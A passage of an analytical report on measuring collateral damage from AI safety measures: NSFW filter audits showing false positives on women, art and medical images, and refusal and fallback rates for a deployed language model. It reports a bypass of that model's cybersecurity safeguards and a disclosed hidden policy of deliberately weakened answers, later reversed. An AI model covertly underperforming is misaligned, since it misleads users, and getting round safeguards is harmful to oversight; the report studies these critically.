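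EraseBench comes closer, because it pairs nudity with the Venus de Milo, an ancient statue of a half-naked woman. But Amara and colleagues report no separate score for the statue. They combine this pair with three others, such as fighting and boxing, and then average preservation with success at erasing. That average could easily hide a low score for the statue.

The usual way of measuring erasure may even count harm to these users as success. Researchers often generate images from I2P, a collection of 4,703 potentially unsafe prompts, and count the exposed body parts with NudeNet, a nudity classifier. ESD reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. NudeNet does not take a picture's purpose into account, so if a midwife asked for an illustration of breastfeeding and the edited model covered the breast, the result would count as a successful erasure. DVE steers images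 away from "nudity" and toward "dressed", so a request for a life drawing could well produce a clothed figure.

A useful test would start with prompts from people who use images of the body in their work. A surgeon might ask for the incision used in open-heart surgery, a midwife for a side view of a baby latching on, and an art teacher for a seated nude in charcoal. Before running the test, the developer would have to decide which of these requests the policy allows. A developer may want to block the nude drawing because it is still nudity, but a cross-section of breast tissue is much harder to object to. If the policy forbids nude drawings, losing the ability to generate them is an intended effect and should be counted separately from collateral damage.

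The original and edited models should then draw each allowed prompt from the same random starting noise. Pictures of clothed people and ordinary objects would help show whether any loss is specific to the body. The comparison will show little damage if the original model already draws allowed subjects badly, for example by giving the heart the wrong number of chambers. In that case, the developer should repeat the comparison with a better generator.

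CLIP can probably identify a mother and a baby in a picture, but it's unlikely to detect that the baby is latching on incorrectly. Specialists should therefore judge the images without knowing which model made them. If the specialists accept 70 percent of the original model's images, about 40 prompts of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-point drop, ignoring the gain from pairing. Detecting a 10-point drop would take about 350 prompts of each kind.

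## Audits of image filters on art, bodies and medicine

A developer can block unwanted requests or pictures with a separate filter instead of erasing nudity from the image generator itself. Similar filters screen pictures before they enter a training set or appear on social media. Many are classifiers for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, a label that usually covers nudity and sex, and sometimes violence.

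Anyone who can run such a filter can audit it. The auditor collects images that the policy allows, runs the filter on them and counts how many it flags. For each group $g$, such as pictures of women, the false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{acceptable images of group } g \text{ that the filter flags}}{\text{all acceptable images of group } g}$$

An audit requires no training and no second model, because a system without the filter would let all of these images through. The share of images blocked directly measures lost access when the filter is on a generator or a social network, but for a filter on training data it measures only what is discarded. Measuring the effect on a model requires training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, as in the experiments on text.

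### Everyday photographs of women and men

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three filters that researchers and developers had used in practice:

- *NSFW-CNN* is an image-recognition network that researchers used to filter a dataset called RedCaps.
- *CLIP-classifier* is a small network that works on CLIP's features. The organization LAION released it with its LAION-5B dataset so that users could filter the images themselves.
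- *CLIP-distance* compares a picture's CLIP vector with those of 17 undisclosed NSFW concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses it to black out generated images.

The audit tested the filters on 11,628 photographs of people from COCO and 11,106 from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection gathered automatically from the web. It used 11,685 pictures without people as a control and treated all of the images as acceptable. The table shows the percentage that each filter flagged.

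| Filter | No people | COCO, men | COCO, women | GCC, men | GCC, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01 | 0.80 | 5.12 | 0.66 | 18.53 |
| CLIP-distance | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 4.11 | 5.55 |

The CLIP-classifier flagged only one of the pictures without people, but almost a fifth of the GCC pictures of women. Using it to filter the GCC pictures would raise the ratio of men to women from 1.75 to 2.14. LAION did not use the classifier to filter LAION-5B, so the bias did not necessarily affect that dataset.

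Some of the gap may come from the content of the pictures, since GCC's collection rules are loose and its pictures of women may include more swimwear or suggestive poses. However, Leu and colleagues found that most of the women in the flagged images were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. They also hid random parts of the pictures to see which parts affected the score. The CLIP-classifier reacted mainly to faces, especially women's. In one picture, it reacted to a woman's face although a man beside her had much more exposed skin. This is good evidence that the filter responds to gender itself, but measuring how strongly would require pictures of men and women matched for clothing and pose.

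Flag rates also varied with age. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1 percent of the 745 pictures of children, and many of the children flagged by the three filters were babies without clothes or in diapers. The CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3 percent of pictures of people aged 15 to 29 and none of the 223 pictures of people aged 65 or older, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as 1.3 percent. All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, whereas the toxicity filters penalized a minority dialect. The rates for skin tone are not broken down by gender, so different proportions of men and women in the two groups could explain part of the difference.

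The audit doesn't measure how much pornography the filters miss. A filter that never flagged anything would have no false positives, so NSFW-CNN's low false positive rates could mean either that it is accurate or that it is lenient.

### Quality filters and the order of filtering

Developers also filter images for quality, which can affect some groups more than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited such a filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw data for the DataComp benchmark. The filter uses CLIP to score how well each image matches its caption, and keeps the 30 percent that score highest.

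Software estimated the gender of the person in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. There were 42 percent more men than women before filtering and 64 percent more afterward. Pairs whose captions mentioned words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than those mentioning other identities. The filter is meant to select for quality, so these disparities are not collateral damage from a safety intervention.

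The audit is still relevant to measuring such damage because its baseline was already filtered. DataComp had applied an NSFW filter to CommonPool, so the audit doesn't count anything that filter removed. If that filter behaved like the CLIP-classifier, the data had lost pictures of women before the audit began. To measure the combined effect, an auditor would need the images from before the first filter.

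The NSFW filter also missed many images from pornographic websites, which Hong and colleagues found in the data left after both filters. Because a filter can discard harmless pictures and still let pornography through, an audit should measure both errors.

### Nudes in art

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) measured both errors in three NSFW filters: NudeNet, which erasure studies often use to count exposed body parts; OpenNSFW2, based on a model from Yahoo; and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

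Don't Delete Art, a group that campaigns against online censorship, gave the researchers 143 contemporary artworks by almost 80 artists. The works depict nudity, and social media platforms had removed all of them, mostly between 2016 and 2023. The researchers also used 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows how many images each filter flagged.

| Filter | Artworks removed by platforms | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
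|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught about the same share of pornography, but OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many of the WikiArt nudes. Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed over a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more lenient rather than better at recognizing art.

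The usual accuracy figures don't reveal these problems. NudeNet's developers reported 94.7 percent accuracy on their own set of 2,000 images, yet the filter flagged over a third of the artworks that platforms had removed.

That figure doesn't measure the risk an artist faces when posting a new work, because every artwork in the set had already been removed from a platform. In this way, the set resembles the questions Ko and colleagues found by searching for an unlearned model's failures. Each of the three filters allowed most of the 143 works, which suggests that the platforms used stricter filters or had other reasons for removing them.

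The three filters often gave different results. Of the 143 removed artworks, all three flagged five, all three passed 55, and they differed on the other 83. They also differed on 37 percent of the WikiArt images. An audit of one filter is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same purpose and a similar design.

NudeNet flagged 8.3 percent of female nudes and 5.5 percent of male nudes on WikiArt, and Private Detector flagged 7.7 and 4.5 percent. OpenNSFW2 flagged female and male nudes at almost the same rate overall. Older art was flagged more often, with OpenNSFW2 flagging 51 percent of female nudes from before 1800 and 21 percent of those made since 2000. Rates also varied widely by artist. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

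All three filters flagged the removed artworks more often than the WikiArt nudes, even though the removed works are contemporary and, on WikiArt, OpenNSFW2 was more lenient toward recent art. One possible reason is that two thirds of the removed works are photographs or photorealistic drawings, which are easier to confuse with pornographic photographs. A photographer would therefore learn little from an audit based on paintings about how these filters treat photographs.

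Riccio and colleagues tried to improve all three filters by training them further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. The retrained filters correctly classified more than 95 percent of new images from the same two sources, but they accepted only about 60 percent of the artworks that platforms had removed. Before the extra training, Private Detector had accepted 78.5 percent of those artworks. A developer who tested Private Detector only on WikiArt would have reported a clear success for artists, even though the training had made the filter much worse for contemporary artists.

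The researchers had better results on art with CLIP, which they used to check whether each image was closer to phrases such as "Nude Art" or to phrases such as "Sexually Explicit Nudity". This method accepted 84.7 percent of the removed artworks and 97.9 percent of the WikiArt nudes, but it caught 82.8 percent of the pornography, compared with NudeNet's 95.8 percent. A platform that used it instead of NudeNet would block fewer artists but let through about four times as much pornography.

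All of these figures assume that the policy allows artistic nudity. Where it does not, a flagged nude is not a false positive.

### Requests for pictures of people

Blocked requests are harder to audit than blocked images, because a generator may reject the prompt, the finished picture or both. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) tested 161 prompts about people on five generators: Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and three from Stability AI. The generators blocked or restricted 24 percent of the 805 attempts.

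The overall figure depends on the choice of prompts. Thirty of them concerned artistic nudity, and most of the others concerned topics that carry a social stigma. The results for particular prompts are more informative:

- Four of the five generators refused to show a breastfeeding baby.
- Only DALL-E 3 produced pictures of a person giving birth, and they were wrong.
- Four generators blocked "a person with syphilis", and four blocked a prompt about anorexia.
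- All five rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a variant of it, even for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture.

Prompts for new versions of famous nudes sometimes worked if they avoided the word "nude". Stability AI's models and Midjourney, for instance, produced pictures based on Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Michelangelo's *David*. So the prompt filters seem to have reacted to keywords rather than to what the picture would show. Four of the five generators blocked "a pole-dancer", while all five allowed "a mafia boss".

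Some of the refusals followed company policy. OpenAI and Midjourney prohibited even non-explicit nudity, and OpenAI also listed public and personal health as a restricted subject. Stability AI's rules did not mention health, yet its Stable Diffusion 3 blocked more of the health prompts than any other model. Those blocks are more likely to be false positives, unless another rule covered them, such as the one against shocking content.

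The researchers tried each prompt once on each generator, and there were only six health prompts. Because image generation is partly random, a second attempt could have given a different result.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used more prompts and also tested harmful ones. A language model wrote harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the researchers kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. Refusal rates on these prompts overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused, but they can be used to compare generators. The table shows the rates for prompts about sexual content.

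| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through the programming interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine categories, generators that blocked more harmful prompts generally also blocked more harmless ones. But this trade-off can vary a good deal. In the first two rows, Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as DALL-E 3, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts was only 1.5 points higher.

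DALL-E 3 refused 18.5 percent of all harmless prompts through the programming interface but 51.7 percent on the ChatGPT website. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website applied stricter rules because it served the general public. An audit of one service therefore can't replace an audit of another that uses the same model.

Companies have since released newer generators, so the exact rates in both studies are out of date. The studies still show how such filters can fail, but they are not evidence of what a user would experience in late 2026.

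### Medical images: blocked or inaccurate

The clearest false positives on medical content come from social media. The *Multiple Case Decision* of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, concerned 15 posts about breast cancer. Meta had removed them under its nudity policy, although the policy allows female nipples in medical and health contexts. According to Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025), the posts included drawings of symptoms, pictures of mastectomy scars and personal stories of treatment. Meta agreed that all 15 removals were wrong.

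Fifteen disputed cases can't give an error rate, but Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* gives some idea of the scale. In 2021, the company improved how Instagram recognizes breast cancer posts from text. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 more posts to human reviewers. Some of these posts may have broken the rules, and calculating a rate would require the total number of breast cancer posts.

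Journalists at The Guardian tested commercial image-rating tools in 2023. According to The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women's Bodies in Photos* (2023), Microsoft's tool was 90 percent confident that a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly was sexually suggestive, and photographs of women at medical examinations were similarly misjudged. Microsoft's tool also rated a picture of two women in underwear 96 percent "racy" and one of men in underwear 14 percent. When the journalists posted both pictures on LinkedIn, the one of the women got eight views in an hour and the one of the men got 655.

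These results are anecdotal, because each comes from one or two pictures. The difference in views could also have other causes, such as chance in who saw each post first. The results are in the same direction as those of the audit by Leu and colleagues, which used thousands of photographs but different filters. The tools may have changed since 2023.

Restrictions on medical images have also limited research on other subjects. For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*, researchers requested photographs of the faces of patients with 14 diseases, such as melanoma and Alzheimer's disease. They had to exclude DALL-E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion because company guidelines prohibited images of patients. Such a rule may protect privacy or prevent misleading pictures, so its effects are not false positives, but educators who need a picture of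 a patient still lose access.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested whether AI models can predict how people feel about a picture, using standard sets of images from psychology. GPT-4.1 refused to respond to nudity and explicit erotic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused pictures of severe injuries, corpses and dead animals. Trauma surgeons, forensic pathologists and veterinarians work with similar pictures, although the ones in the study are not clinical photographs. The researchers repeated their comparison without the blocked pictures. This is fair when measuring how well models judge emotions, but it would be a mistake in a study of collateral damage because it removes every case in which the user got no answer.

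Much of the research on AI medical illustration concerns inaccuracy rather than filtering. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* reviews several such studies, including one in which Temsah and colleagues had DALL-E 3 draw 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts. Reviewers judged 80.8 percent of them anatomically incorrect or fabricated. *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* found that DALL-E's pictures scored as high as the control images for detail and clarity but significantly lower for anatomical accuracy.

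A generator may draw a heart incorrectly because it has seen too few good diagrams or is bad at anatomy, so the error is not evidence of a safety filter. The review also notes that ChatGPT-4o rated AI-made illustrations of eye surgery more favorably than human reviewers did, so using an automatic judge could hide this kind of failure.

Filters and company rules have blocked legitimate medical images and requests, most clearly those involving breasts, birth and stigmatized illnesses. How often this happens to clinicians is unknown, because none of these studies started from a representative sample of the images or prompts that clinicians use. The rate may differ by specialty, since a filter that blocks many of a breast surgeon's images may rarely affect a dermatologist who mostly photographs forearms.

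### Vision-language filters and their test sets

Newer filters use vision-language models, which take both a picture and written instructions. In principle, such a model can apply a rule that allows mastectomy scars but not pornography. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared three such filters with five older ones, including NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter. The vision-language models recognized a wider range of unsafe content, and GPT-4V did best overall. Some older filters did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, partly because the AI-generated ones often show unsafe content in an artistic style.

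Filters don't always follow a written policy, however. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a user giving a filter two alternative rules for a nude artwork, one classifying nude art as adult content and the other as normal. The paper reports that its own model followed the instructions, while GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 did not. This is a single example from the developers of a competing filter, so it shows only that such failures happen.

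*ASCG* (November 2026) describes NudeNet, one of the older filters, as a widely adopted default for testing whether image generators are safe. It warns that such detectors may flag swimwear or athletic clothing, which rewards developers for suppressing too much. Filters based on CLIP can give a good safety score to a picture that has degraded into noise. The paper argues for using vision-language models to judge both safety and whether the picture still shows what it should.

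It is still unclear whether the newer filters treat women, artists and patients more fairly. The overall scores in *UnsafeBench* can't show this, because they combine false positives with missed images and are not separated by who appears in the picture. All of the test images, including the 6,098 that the researchers labeled safe, came from searches for 158 keywords related to unsafe content. The safe images are useful for finding a filter's weak points, but the false-positive rate on them would probably be higher than on an ordinary photo album.

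The labels are uncertain as well. Qu and colleagues labeled the images themselves, and their agreement score was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When people disagree about whether an image is safe, a "false positive" may only mean that the filter's output matched the minority's label.

*State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (Akyon and Temizel, 2023) found a similar problem in three common test sets for nudity filters. On the simplest set, which has only the labels "safe" and "adult", six networks all scored between 0.978 and 0.991 out of 1, so the test barely distinguishes them. The other two sets have a "sexy" category, but only one includes explicit nudity in it. A photograph of a breast self-examination fits none of these labels well, so a filter could score almost perfectly on such a test and still block the photograph.

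## Records from a deployed system: Claude Fable 5

A company that runs a safety classifier on its own service can see every request and which ones the classifier flags, while outside auditors have to rely on test sets. Anthropic has published a few figures from such data for Claude Fable 5, a language model it released on June 9, 2026. Several outside organizations have also reported how often the same safeguards interfered with their tests. The figures range from under 5 percent to nearly 100 percent, mainly because they cover different inputs.

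### The launch figure

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Everyone else got Fable 5. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation*, which means training a competing model on a model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

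Anthropic said in its launch announcement that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back for the time being. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said the company had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

These statements are compatible. Suppose 3 percent of sessions concern biology or chemistry and all of them fall back, and another 1.5 percent fall back for other reasons. The overall rate is then 4.5 percent, but someone who uses the model only for biology gets the weaker model every time.

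The figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic counted sessions, so a session with one fallback in 50 requests counts the same as a session in which all 50 fell back. The count includes requests the safeguards were supposed to catch, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The announcement gives no separate rates for biologists, clinicians or security engineers.

### Earlier classifiers on ordinary traffic

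Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for the next generation.

Fable 5's figure of up to 5 percent is a share of sessions, while the earlier 0.05 percent is a share of requests, so the hundredfold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. If each request has a 0.05 percent chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, about 1 percent of sessions with 20 requests will contain at least one trigger. Fable 5's classifiers also cover most of biology and chemistry, while the earlier ones blocked what Anthropic calls a narrow selection of requests related to bioweapons.

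Both rates are averages over traffic, so either could be low even if every request on a rare subject such as virology were blocked. The refusal rates that Cheng and colleagues measured for Google's and OpenAI's image generators aren't comparable, because they don't come from traffic.

### Rates on other inputs

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from organizations that tested Fable 5 around the time of its launch. The table lists these results alongside Anthropic's figure.

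| Inputs | What the organization counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Users' sessions with Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks that fell back | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks refused or handed over | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | Questions refused | Nearly 100% |

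Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, so a test with more science questions would have produced a higher fallback rate. The safeguards also flagged science questions in Agents' Last Exam, labeling them "cybersecurity or biology".

Task length may also have raised the rate on Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 sometimes switched to the weaker model partway through a task, and a long task has more steps at which this can happen. If each step had a 1 percent chance of triggering a classifier, about a third of 40-step tasks would trigger one. People who use the model for long projects may therefore encounter the safeguards more often than people who ask short questions, even on the same subject.

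None of these tests is a sample of what users ask. The first two probably contain far more difficult science than ordinary traffic does, so 8 or 35 percent would overstate the rate for a typical customer. But the result from Vals AI is probably close to what a biologist experienced in June, and it agrees with Anthropic's description of the launch.

### Counting refusals as failures

What happened to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered in place of Fable 5. Through the API, the request was refused unless the developer had turned on this fallback. Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that includes Opus 4.8's answers and one that counts every refusal as a failure.

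| Test | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |

The Vals Index is an overall score for economically useful tasks, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score by the equivalent of about 75 questions and moved it from second place to 94th, but hardly changed its Vals Index score. By the dilution formula, a loss the size of GPQA Diamond's would lower the index by 0.22 points if the affected questions made up about 0.6 percent of it.

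Both GPQA Diamond scores come from the system with its safeguards on, so measuring collateral damage also requires a score from the same model without them. Outside testers couldn't get that score because they had no access to Mythos 5. The two scores still limit how large the loss can be, because no model can score above 100 percent. Someone who received the fallback answers lost at most 6.8 points. A developer who received refusals lost at most 44.4 points, and at least 37.6 if Fable 5 would have done no worse than Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions.

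An exam on which the weaker model already does well can't measure much of what researchers lose when they get the fallback. Anthropic reported that in blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. A molecular biologist who got the fallback would lose that advantage, while a student answering exam questions might notice no difference.

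Agents' Last Exam gives a rough estimate for longer tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, but only 17.6 percent of those in which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, but a difference in difficulty doesn't seem to explain the drop, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 percent in the combined results. The switch to a weaker model probably caused much of the drop.

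The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, however. If the safeguards intervened in 35 percent of tasks, Fable 5's combined pass rate should be about 21.0 percent, but the reported rate is 22.0 percent. The evaluators may have counted some tasks differently in the two calculations.

### The redeployment in July

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

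The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The new classifier blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how much more often.

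The benefit of this change is debatable. Anthropic says that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking it in Fable 5 therefore denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also argues more broadly that a wide safety margin makes it harder for a successful bypass to reach dangerous abilities. This may well be true, but evaluating the trade-off would also require knowing how many more times programmers were interrupted.

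### The August update

On August 7, Anthropic introduced a more precise biology classifier. To build it, the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. The company expected far fewer fallbacks for people learning biology or asking about symptoms or lab results, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

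The fall in *total* fallbacks must differ between products, because the update changed only the biology classifier. If biology causes a share $b$ of a product's fallbacks, and all other fallbacks stay the same, the total falls by

$$\text{fall in total fallbacks} = 0.85\,b$$

For example, if biology caused 60 percent of the fallbacks in a chat app, the total would fall by 51 percent. In a coding tool where biology caused 10 percent and cybersecurity caused most of the rest, the total would fall by 8.5 percent. The same classifier would look like a much bigger improvement in the chat app, even if a biology question were equally likely to get through in both products.

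The 85 percent is also an average. Requests that Anthropic considers *dual-use*, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes, still fell back after the update. These include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic stated that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A virologist whose requests all fell back in June could therefore have seen no improvement in August. Requests from a doctor treating a poisoned patient might or might not fall back, since the policy allows more clinical work but still restricts toxicology.

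A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85 percent only to benign requests about elementary biology and medical questions, not to all biology-related fallbacks. Suppose that 100 biology requests fell back before the update, 80 of them elementary and 20 from professional research. If the new classifier flags 85 percent fewer of the elementary requests and just as many of the others, 32 fallbacks remain, a fall of 68 percent. Both descriptions can be accurate only if professional requests made up very little of the data that Anthropic tested.

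Under Anthropic's policy, a blocked virology question isn't a false positive, but it is still a loss to the virologist. Anthropic estimated at launch that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein design experts. Outside researchers with access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5 could not get that help, though they could still use an Opus model.

### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and verified access

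Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with revised cybersecurity safeguards. It said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session on average from these safeguards. The same announcement describes the change as 60 percent fewer false positives, which may be a different figure because some interventions can be correct.

Some of the reduction came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, which Fable 5 was not supposed to do. If 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had concerned such requests, allowing them would have cut interventions by 40 percent without making the classifier more accurate. Security professionals benefit whether the reduction comes from policy or accuracy, but only in work that the new policy allows. Requests for penetration testing, in which they attack a system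 with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model.

The baseline also matters, because Anthropic compared the new safeguards with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the stricter classifier from July. If that classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60 percent cut would bring them to 60, only 40 percent below the number at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that false positives were lower than at launch, but gives no percentage in its summary. It also reports that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

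The launch of Fable 5.1 also provided a rare comparison of the same model with and without safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Because the two have identical weights, the safeguards are the most obvious explanation for the 5.1-point difference, but it could also be due to chance. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for a related science test, and with errors of that size, a 5.1-point difference would be inconclusive.

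The scoring of interventions can also affect comparisons between versions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent and Fable 5 scored 17.1 percent. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, whereas an Opus model finished the affected tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the scoring rather than a better model or a more precise classifier.

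Anthropic set up two access programs for professionals whose work remained restricted. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 then.

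The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced on October 6, and says the safeguards on generally available models still "block most cyber work". *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continued this arrangement in November. Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through either program.

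These programs reduce collateral damage for anyone they admit, but they also change the traffic from which Anthropic calculates fallback rates. When a virology laboratory moves to Mythos, its requests no longer count toward Fable's rate. That rate can fall even though the classifier is no more precise and the virologists still waiting for approval are no better off. To measure the effect on a profession, Anthropic would have to count the profession's members across both models and include applicants it had rejected or not yet reviewed.

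### Anthropic's reasons for accepting the cost

Anthropic blocked so much biology mainly because of the possible scale of the harm. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The company also argued that harmful requests can be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user could therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

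The other reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, so it preferred to start with a very broad one and narrow it later. It also considered an answer from Opus 4.8 much better for the user than a refusal.

Few biologists lost anything in June compared with a delayed launch, because they could use Opus 4.8 in either case, but biologists lost a great deal if the baseline is Mythos 5. The delayed launch is the right baseline for deciding whether to release the model with a crude filter or hold it back. The Mythos 5 baseline is needed to decide how urgently to improve the filter, and it became more relevant as the restrictions on professional research continued through the autumn.

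These arguments can justify accepting a lot of collateral damage to legitimate users, but they don't establish how much there was. To establish that, Anthropic would have to publish fallback rates for groups such as clinicians and virologists, and some measure of how much worse the fallback answers were.

### User reports and hidden restrictions

Without such rates, individual complaints are useful in the way that case reports are in medicine. A report of one patient's reaction to a drug shows that the reaction can occur, but not how often.

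Silicon Canals, a news site, reported in June that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause certain brain diseases. Any biology textbook explains the basics, which suggests that the classifier was reacting to the subject rather than to any danger in the question. The report is stronger evidence than most anecdotes because anyone with access to the model at the time could have repeated the test.

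After the August update, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had reported harmless requests triggering the safeguards, and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. If so, the fallback did not always work as smoothly as Anthropic described. A joke in the article, that Fable 5 still refused to say where babies come from, is evidence of users' frustration but not of a particular error.

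Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". His opinion carries some weight because he was criticizing his own employer's product in a post that otherwise praised it. But he gave only a general impression and didn't identify who was affected.

None of these reports can provide a rate. People are more likely to post about a blocked question than an answered one, which makes the problem look more common than it is. But the reports leave out users who quietly gave up on the product.

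Users also can't report a loss of quality that they don't know about. This became an issue on launch day, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models. Unlike the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, this one was "not visible to the user".

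Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. If requests about developing advanced models made up 0.1 percent of traffic, it would weaken the answers to 30 percent of those requests.

Researchers and policy experts objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". As Goldman reports them, their objections were to a paragraph in the system card, not to bad answers they had received. Without that paragraph, a researcher who got a weak answer would probably have blamed the model's ability or the wording of the prompt. Complaints could then have stayed near zero however many people the restriction affected.

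Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. In an update quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

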